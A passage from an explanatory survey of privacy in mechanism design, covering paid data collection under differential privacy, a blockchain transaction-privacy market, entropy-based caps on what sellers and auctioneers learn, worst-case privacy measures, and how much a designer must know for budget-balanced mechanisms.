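The proof starts with *n* people who are all healthy and indifferent to privacy. Suppose Ann becomes ill and places a huge value *L* on her privacy, and that this value then falls to 0. An ill Ann who didn't care about privacy could claim a value of *L*, so the mechanism can't pay her more for *L* than for 0. Her payment is therefore at most some finite amount *P*, however large *L* is. If *L* is large enough, changing the probability of some set of estimates by 1/(6*n*) would harm her by more than *P*. The mechanism must not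 leave her worse off, so each of the two changes to Ann must alter the probability of any set of estimates by less than 1/(6*n*). Repeating both changes for everyone else makes the whole population ill, but alters that probability by less than 2*n*/(6*n*), or one-third, in total. A usefully accurate estimate would require a larger change.

The theorem holds only if people object to very small effects. If they didn't, the analyst could pay everyone a flat fee and look at 1,000 records chosen at random from a million. Each person would then have only a one in 1,000 chance of affecting the result.

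### If illness can only raise the price

Nissim and colleagues avoid their theorem by counting fewer disclosures as privacy losses. For many traits, one answer is clearly more sensitive than the other, and it seems reasonable that being ill, for example, would raise a person's privacy value and never lower it. With *monotonic* privacy valuations, an ill person minds only if observers can distinguish them from a healthy person with the same or a lower value, and a healthy person minds only if observers can distinguish them from an ill person with the same or a higher value. People therefore mind revealing their privacy value only because of what it implies about their health. This assumption would be poor where the privacy value is itself sensitive.

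The analyst fixes *B* and *ε* in advance. The analyst pays *B*/*n* to everyone who names a value of at most *B*/(2*εn*) and counts their true records. Everyone else receives nothing, and the analyst counts them as healthy. The analyst then publishes the count plus noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 people, *B* is $100,000 and *ε* is 0.01. The fee is then $10, and the cut-off is $500.

Nobody ends up worse off, however high their privacy value. If Ann is ill and her value is $800, the analyst counts her as healthy, just as if she were healthy with a value of $800 or less, so she loses nothing. People with values up to $500 lose at most $5 and receive $10. This assumes that observers can't see individual payments, which would show which side of the cut-off each person was on.

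Everyone with a value up to $500 does best by reporting it honestly. Claiming more than $500 would forfeit the $10 fee and gain them privacy worth at most $10. Ann might lie, since by claiming $500 she would collect $10 and lose at most $8. But her lie would improve the estimate, because the analyst would then count her as ill.

The estimate's error depends on how many ill people have values above the cut-off. If there are 200, the estimate is no more than 500 too low or 300 too high at least 90% of the time.

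These guarantees hold if each person loses at most *v*ᵢ*ε*, whereas Ghosh and Roth's auction requires the loss to be exactly *v*ᵢ*ε*.

The analyst has to guess a suitable budget, and Nissim and colleagues prove that no other design avoids this. Even with monotonic valuations, no mechanism can be accurate for every list of privacy values if it leaves nobody worse off, always makes finite payments and is truthful for people who don't care about privacy. This result uses much the same assumptions about losses as before.

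A second lower bound limits accuracy when payments are capped. It assumes that a person's loss is at least their privacy value times their effect on the estimate. In the example, no mechanism that pays at most $10 to people who don't care about privacy can guarantee more than a 70% chance that the error due to noise is below ten people. The proposed mechanism keeps the error that low only about 9% of the time. Although the paper's abstract describes its lower bounds as matching, Nissim and colleagues acknowledge that this one is loose.

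### Offers on the street

In *Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012), a surveyor stops random passers-by and offers each a fixed sum for their data. This method doesn't need a budget in advance or any assumption about how illness affects prices.

Ligett and Roth first had to change how they modeled people's privacy loss. If a person's loss depended only on the privacy parameter *ε* of the whole survey, it would be the same whether she accepted or refused, so she would accept any positive payment. She would also bear the full loss just by being asked. Ligett and Roth therefore split the survey into two parts. The first uses only people's decisions to accept or refuse, and the second uses the data of those who accept, so someone who refuses loses only the privacy that the refusal itself gives away.

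The surveyor works in rounds, approaching new people each time and raising the offer by a fixed percentage. After each round, the surveyor adds noise to the number of acceptances. Once the noisy count shows that nearly everyone has accepted, the surveyor publishes a noisy average from that round.

Ann accepts whenever the offer covers her loss from both parts. She may also accept less, because she loses something by refusing too. These extra acceptances only help the surveyor. The estimated share of ill people is within *α* of the true share at least two-thirds of the time. If losses are proportional to *ε*, the survey's expected cost is not much more than the cost of a somewhat more accurate survey whose designer knew everyone's privacy value and offered everyone the same price.

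The formulas still require very large surveys. For *α* = 0.1, the first round alone involves 10,000 people, and 98.75% of them must accept. If that share of the population values its privacy at $500 or less and offers rise by 15% a round, the surveyor may end up offering $101 each to about 45,000 people in round 33. Ligett and Roth did not try to find the best constants.

The surveyor also gives up individual rationality. If only ill people refuse a generous offer, refusing reveals as much as answering would, but they aren't paid for the privacy they lose. Pai and Roth describe these as offers people "can refuse, but can't avoid".

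In *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, Fleischer and Lyu (2012) prevent the decision to accept or refuse a contract from revealing anything. Suppose healthy people's privacy values are evenly spread between $0 and $100, and ill people's between $0 and $1,000. With *ε* = 0.1, the analyst offers everyone the same contract, which pays $5 if their record shows they are healthy and $50 if it shows they are ill. Half of each group accepts, so neither accepting nor refusing is evidence of illness. But the analyst has to know both distributions exactly, because acceptance may otherwise reveal something about a person's health.

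All these methods assume that the analyst can check the data. In *Buying Private Data without Verification*, Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014) drop this assumption and pay people according to how well their answers predict a noisy average of everyone's answers. An ill person has reason to think illness is somewhat more common than a healthy person would, so answering honestly can bring a higher expected payment. Honesty is only an equilibrium, so Ann's reason to be honest depends on others being honest too. The analyst must also know how likely each combination of answers is and have a rough upper limit on how much people value their privacy. Under an assumption about privacy costs like that of Chen and colleagues, the total cost of the survey approaches zero as the population grows.

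### A market for transaction privacy

Specialised traders called *searchers* watch pending transactions on blockchains such as Ethereum and profit from them, for example by buying just before a large order and selling just after it. *Selling Privacy in Blockchain Transactions* (Chionas, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting users sell searchers the right to execute a transaction while hiding some of its details. A larger *ε* makes the transaction more valuable to searchers but gives the user less privacy.

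A single user can hold a descending auction in which each round lowers the price and reveals more. If the privacy cost rises fast enough from round to round, an auction with *ℓ* rounds can earn the user at least 1 − 1/*e*^*ℓ* of the best possible revenue net of privacy cost, which is about 95% for three rounds.

With many users and searchers, a matchmaker sets the terms. It knows the distributions of searchers' values and users' privacy costs. These values and costs are all independent, and each searcher wants at most one transaction. The matchmaker pairs each transaction with a likely buyer and chooses a privacy level. It offers the transaction for half that buyer's expected value, but only if the expected value is at least four times the user's expected privacy cost. Searchers arrive one by one and choose from what is left, and their payments go directly to the users.

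Suppose the expected value is $40 and the user's privacy cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $20. The price is then $20, which every user would accept. The matchmaker still approaches each user only half the time, because the proof requires each such transaction to reach the market with probability exactly one-half.

Chionas and colleagues prove that this market is strategy-proof, individually rational and budget balanced, because users receive exactly what searchers pay. They also state that it achieves at least one-sixth of the maximum expected welfare. Some loss is unavoidable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that even with one buyer and one seller, no mechanism can in general have these three properties and always be efficient.

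The model counts the privacy cost twice. It subtracts the cost from the price when a user sells, and also credits her with the same amount when she keeps her transaction. If her cost is $15, she gains $5 by selling at $20 and $15 by not selling, yet she is supposed to sell under the mechanism. The proofs make sense if the cost counts only once. The welfare proof also takes the matchmaker's privacy levels as given, so it doesn't show how much better other levels might do.

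Ghosh and Roth's impossibility doesn't arise here because users mind only what the sale reveals about the transaction. A user who turns down $20 reveals that her privacy cost is higher than that, but in this model that disclosure doesn't harm her.

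## What does a limit on the designer's knowledge cost in surplus or revenue?

Paying people for lost privacy works only if they know how much they value it. A regulator who doubts that they do could instead limit how much the designer may learn about anyone. *Bayesian privacy* (Eilat, Eliaz and Mu, 2021) takes this approach because research suggests that most consumers don't fully understand what happens when companies record information about them.

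Their designer starts with a belief about a person's type and revises it after seeing what that person does. The privacy loss is the *relative entropy* between the two beliefs,

Σ *g*(*t*) ln(*g*(*t*)/*f*(*t*)),

where *f*(*t*) is the probability that the designer gave to type *t* beforehand and *g*(*t*) is the probability afterwards.

Suppose a seller thinks Ann is equally likely to be a keen buyer or a reluctant one. If her behaviour raises the probability that she is keen to 90%, her privacy loss is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If it reveals her type with certainty, her loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. For a seller who was already 99% sure that she was keen, her loss would be 0.01 if her behaviour confirmed this, but 4.6 if it revealed that she was reluctant. This measure doesn't count what the seller already knew as a loss, whereas differential privacy does not adjust for prior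 beliefs.

Relative entropy ignores how far apart the remaining types are. Eilat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that greater distance can make information either less or more intrusive. Knowing that someone lives on one of two neighbouring streets reveals more than knowing that they live in one of two distant cities. But knowing that someone is either extremely overweight or extremely underweight is more intrusive than knowing that they weigh either 150 or 160 pounds.

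### Fewer products on the menu

In Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen's 1978 model, a monopolist sells a product in several qualities. A buyer of type *θ* who gets quality *q* at price *p* gains *θq* − *p*. The seller cannot observe *θ*, so it offers a menu of qualities and prices and lets buyers choose. Suppose *θ* is equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 and $2, and quality *q* costs *q*²/2 dollars to produce.

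The most profitable menu gives type *θ* a quality of 2*θ* − 2 at a price of *θ*² − 1. Each type chooses a different item, so a buyer who takes quality 1 for $1.25 must have type 1.5. The purchase narrows the possible types from a continuous range to a single number, which makes the relative entropy infinite.

Any finite cap therefore forces the seller to offer the same item to a range of types. If a share *m* of buyers choose an item, a purchase reveals only that the buyer belongs to that group, and the loss is ln(1/*m*). If the loss from any purchase is capped at *κ*, every item must attract at least a share *e*^(−*κ*) of buyers. With a cap of ln 2, for example, each item needs at least half the buyers, so the menu can have at most two items.

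| Minimum share per item | Best menu | Seller's profit per buyer | Average buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | Quality 1 for $1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1/2 | Quality 0.5 for $0.50, or 1.5 for $2 | $0.625 | $0.375 |
| 1/3 | Quality 0.33 for $0.33, 1 for $1.22, or 1.67 for $2.33 | $0.648 | $0.352 |
| None | A different item for every type | $0.667 | $0.333 |

Limiting the seller to one item cuts its profit by a quarter, but a limit of three cuts it by less than 3%. Buyers gain whatever the seller loses, so total surplus stays at $1. An unrestricted seller lowers the quality of its cheap items to give keen buyers a reason to pay for better ones. A seller with only one item can't do this, and no type of buyer is worse off than under the unrestricted menu.

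Total surplus can also change. With quadratic costs, offering a single item gives the highest total surplus if higher types are more common than lower ones, and the lowest if they are less common. When higher types are less common, a regulator has to choose between helping buyers and preserving total surplus. Buyers as a group do best with a single item and worst with no cap whenever marginal cost is convex and the distribution of types meets a standard condition. Eilat and colleagues prove this result only for those two extremes, so buyers may not gain from every tightening of a cap in between.

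These results assume that the seller wants to serve everyone. If types vary more widely, the seller may prefer to sell nothing to the lowest types. The people who buy nothing then form a separate group, which must also meet the minimum share.

A regulator could enforce the cap using only sales figures, without knowing what the seller believed about its customers. The US government already applies similar rules to official statistics, often requiring each published figure to cover a minimum number of people or firms.

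Eilat and colleagues show that the seller gains nothing from a menu that some buyers respond to at random. The cap also allows such menus, and random responses make buyers' choices less informative, but buyers randomise only when they are indifferent between items. Noise has a larger role in *Binary mechanisms under privacy-preserving noise* (2025), which studies public-good decisions. In its model, a random process flips some people's reports, so anyone can blame an unwelcome report on the noise.

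### Average losses and worst cases

Eilat and colleagues also consider a looser rule, which caps only the average loss. A cap of 0.5 on every purchase would limit the seller to one item, but the same cap on the average allows two, one for 80% of buyers and one for the other 20%. The loss is ln 1.25, or 0.22, for the larger group and ln 5, or 1.61, for the smaller, which averages 0.5. Profit rises from 50 cents to 58 cents per buyer because the seller can learn a lot about a few people.

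In *Worst-Case Privacy*, Liu (2025) objects to such averages. Liu argues that if a retailer may not find out every customer's demand, it should not be allowed to find out the demand of a random 10% either. This principle of *uniform protection* reflects laws that treat privacy as an individual right, such as the ban on census publications that identify any particular person's data.

Liu proves that every privacy measure consistent with uniform protection assigns a loss to each possible observation and takes the largest, provided that the measure never rates a more informative way of collecting data as more private. Differential privacy and the cap on every purchase both have this form, but mutual information doesn't because it is an average. When a measure takes the largest loss, a regulator can prove a violation from one unacceptable observation, without knowing how often it occurs.

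The loss from each observation depends on what people need protection from. Liu shows that if the danger is that someone will guess a sensitive attribute, the loss should depend on how much likelier the observation is under one value of the attribute than under another. The regulator can give more weight to some pairs of values. For example, distinguishing people with HIV from healthy people may do more harm than distinguishing people with a fever from healthy people.

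By this measure, workers' privacy in a labour market conflicts with their other interests. Among the stable ways to match workers to firms, the one best for firms is worst for workers, but it reveals the least about workers' preferences. Within a natural class of stable mechanisms, a change that benefits workers never reveals less about their preferences, because the jobs they get correspond more closely to the jobs they wanted.

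In voting, Liu finds that the best rule under a strict limit chooses the less popular option when the vote is extremely lopsided. An example with three voters, each equally likely to vote yes or no, shows how this protects their privacy. Under majority rule, "yes" wins with probability 3/4 if Ann votes yes and 1/4 if she votes no, so the result is evidence of her vote. If the designer reverses every unanimous vote, "yes" wins with probability 1/2 however she votes, so nobody can infer anything about her vote from the result alone. But three people who agree then never get what they want. Liu presents the reversal as an illustration of what the privacy limit does, not as a practical proposal.

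### Bidding in categories

Limiting what an auctioneer may learn has a similar effect to limiting what a monopolist may learn. Eilat and colleagues consider auctions where bidders report only which range their value falls in. The bidder in the highest range wins, and the auctioneer breaks ties at random. If Ann and Ben have independent values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 and $2, ranges of equal width bring in the most revenue.

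| Number of ranges | Expected revenue | Expected value to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $1.25 | $1.625 |
| 3 | $1.296 | $1.648 |
| 10 | $1.330 | $1.665 |
| Exact values | $1.333 | $1.667 |

With one range, the auctioneer learns nothing and gives the item to a random bidder. Two ranges recover three-quarters of the lost revenue and surplus, and with ten the remaining loss is negligible. With five or more bidders, the most profitable design makes every range as narrow as the cap allows except the lowest, which covers all remaining values. This gives the auctioneer more detail about high values, which are more likely to decide the auction. Eilat and colleagues compare only auctions that treat all bidders alike, and an auction with different ranges for different bidders might do better.

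### What an outsider learns from the price

Many public bodies publish the winner's name and the price after an auction, partly to discourage corruption. In *Privacy Preserving Auctions*, Eilat and colleagues look for the auction that reveals least about the winner's value to an outsider who sees only the name and the price. Here they measure the average loss of privacy.

Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the price in a second-price auction is 0.6, the outsider knows only that the winner's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. In a first-price auction with two bidders, each bids half their value, so the outsider can infer from a price of 0.4 that the winner's value is exactly 0.8.

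Eilat and colleagues prove that the second-price auction has the lowest average loss of any strategy-proof auction that always gives the item to the bidder with the highest value and never charges more than that value. With the right reserve price, it also has the lowest loss among strategy-proof auctions that maximise revenue and never charge a winner more than her value. Both results assume that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which must meet a standard condition.

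The competing auctions differ in how they randomise the payment. In a strategy-proof auction that always picks the highest bidder, the winner must pay the second-highest bid on average, but the payment can vary. If Ann bids 0.8 and Ben bids 0.6, the auctioneer could charge Ann 0.8 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. But an outsider who saw her pay 0.8 would know her value exactly.

The proof starts from the fact that the winner's value is never below the price, which is enough to make the price informative about the value. The price reveals least when the two are related as if they had been drawn independently and only the pairs with the value above the price had been kept. The second-price auction produces exactly this relationship. Randomising the payment spreads prices more widely around the same average, and Eilat and colleagues show that this can only increase the minimum loss.

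The conclusion changes if bidders may end up worse off, as long as they don't expect to when they bid. The auctioneer could then charge Ann 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The outsider sees only a 0 or a 1, and almost any value could lead to either. With two bidders, this reduces the average loss from 0.31 to 0.03. The auctioneer can bring the loss as close to zero as they like by making the higher payment large enough. But if that payment were 100, Ann would have a 0.6% chance of paying it for something worth 0.8 to her. Eilat and colleagues use such auctions only to show what randomness can do, and don't recommend them.

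The second-price auction protects winners' privacy well on average, but not in every case. If the price is 0.99, the outsider knows the winner's value to within 0.01. Prices can come arbitrarily close to 1, so the privacy loss in some cases would exceed any finite cap.

A sealed-bid auction also still reveals every bidder's value to the auctioneer, which would be an infinite privacy loss under the measure that Eilat and colleagues apply to the monopolist. Their result for outsiders is unaffected, because it depends only on what the notice reveals. An ascending auction is better than a sealed-bid auction by the standard of contextual privacy, but the two are equal under a measure based only on the notice.

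### What must the designer already know?

Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much a designer must know in advance to carry out rules that would otherwise be impossible to implement. The paper starts from a 1977 result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. If people may value the options in any way at all, every mechanism that is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational sometimes needs money from outside. Such a mechanism therefore cannot always be budget balanced, with payments that add up to zero.

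Suppose Ann and Ben own neighbouring farms and disagree about the boundary. Let *S* be the largest total gain that any settlement could bring them. In a strategy-proof and efficient mechanism, if a change in Ann's valuations raises *S* by a dollar, her final gain must also rise by a dollar. For some valuations she could have, *S* would be close to zero, and even then she must not lose by taking part. Her gain must therefore be at least *S*. The same is true of Ben, so their gains must add up to at least 2*S*, but the settlement produces only *S*.

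A mediator who has a rough idea of *S* can avoid this problem by, in effect, charging each owner a fixed fee for any settlement. Suppose the mediator knows that *S*, if positive, is between $5,000 and $10,000. Each owner's fee is then $5,000. The owners report what each possible boundary is worth to them, and the mediator chooses the best one if the total gain is at least $5,000. Otherwise the boundary stays where it is and nobody pays anything.

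If the best boundary is worth $12,000 to Ann and costs Ben $4,000, *S* is $8,000. Ann pays $9,000, which is Ben's loss plus the fee. Ben receives $7,000, which is Ann's gain minus the fee. Each ends up $3,000 better off, and $2,000 is left over. Telling the truth is best for both because each owner's final gain is the total gain minus a fee they cannot influence.

In general, with *n* participants, it is enough to know a number *r* such that *S* is either zero or between (*n* − 1)*r*/*n* and *r*. The more people take part, the more precise this knowledge has to be. For two people the upper limit can be twice the lower one, but for ten people it can be only about 11% higher.

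Nakamura proves that this range cannot be any wider. If it extended lower, somebody would sometimes lose by taking part, and if it extended higher, the mechanism would sometimes need outside money. If there are three or more options, counting the status quo, the designer must know *S* exactly whenever it is positive in order to guarantee budget balance. With that knowledge, the designer can divide the whole gain equally. These theorems rule out vaguer knowledge of the same kind, but they don't rule out that a different kind of information would also be enough.

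A mediator may also get the range wrong. The table shows what happens when the mediator sets *r* at $10,000.

| True value of *S* | Each owner's gain | Money left over |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $0, because the boundary doesn't move | $0 |
| $8,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| $12,000 | $7,000 | −$2,000 |

Even when the range is wrong, the owners do best by telling the truth, and neither is worse off than before. But the mediator either misses a worthwhile settlement or has to cover a $2,000 shortfall. To guard against a shortfall, the mediator can choose a larger *r*, but this leaves the owners with less and makes the boundary less likely to move.

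The mediator doesn't have to know in advance which boundary is best or how much either owner values it. Land records and crop yields might be enough to estimate the total. But this does little to protect the owners' privacy, because the mechanism still requires them to report what every possible boundary is worth to them.
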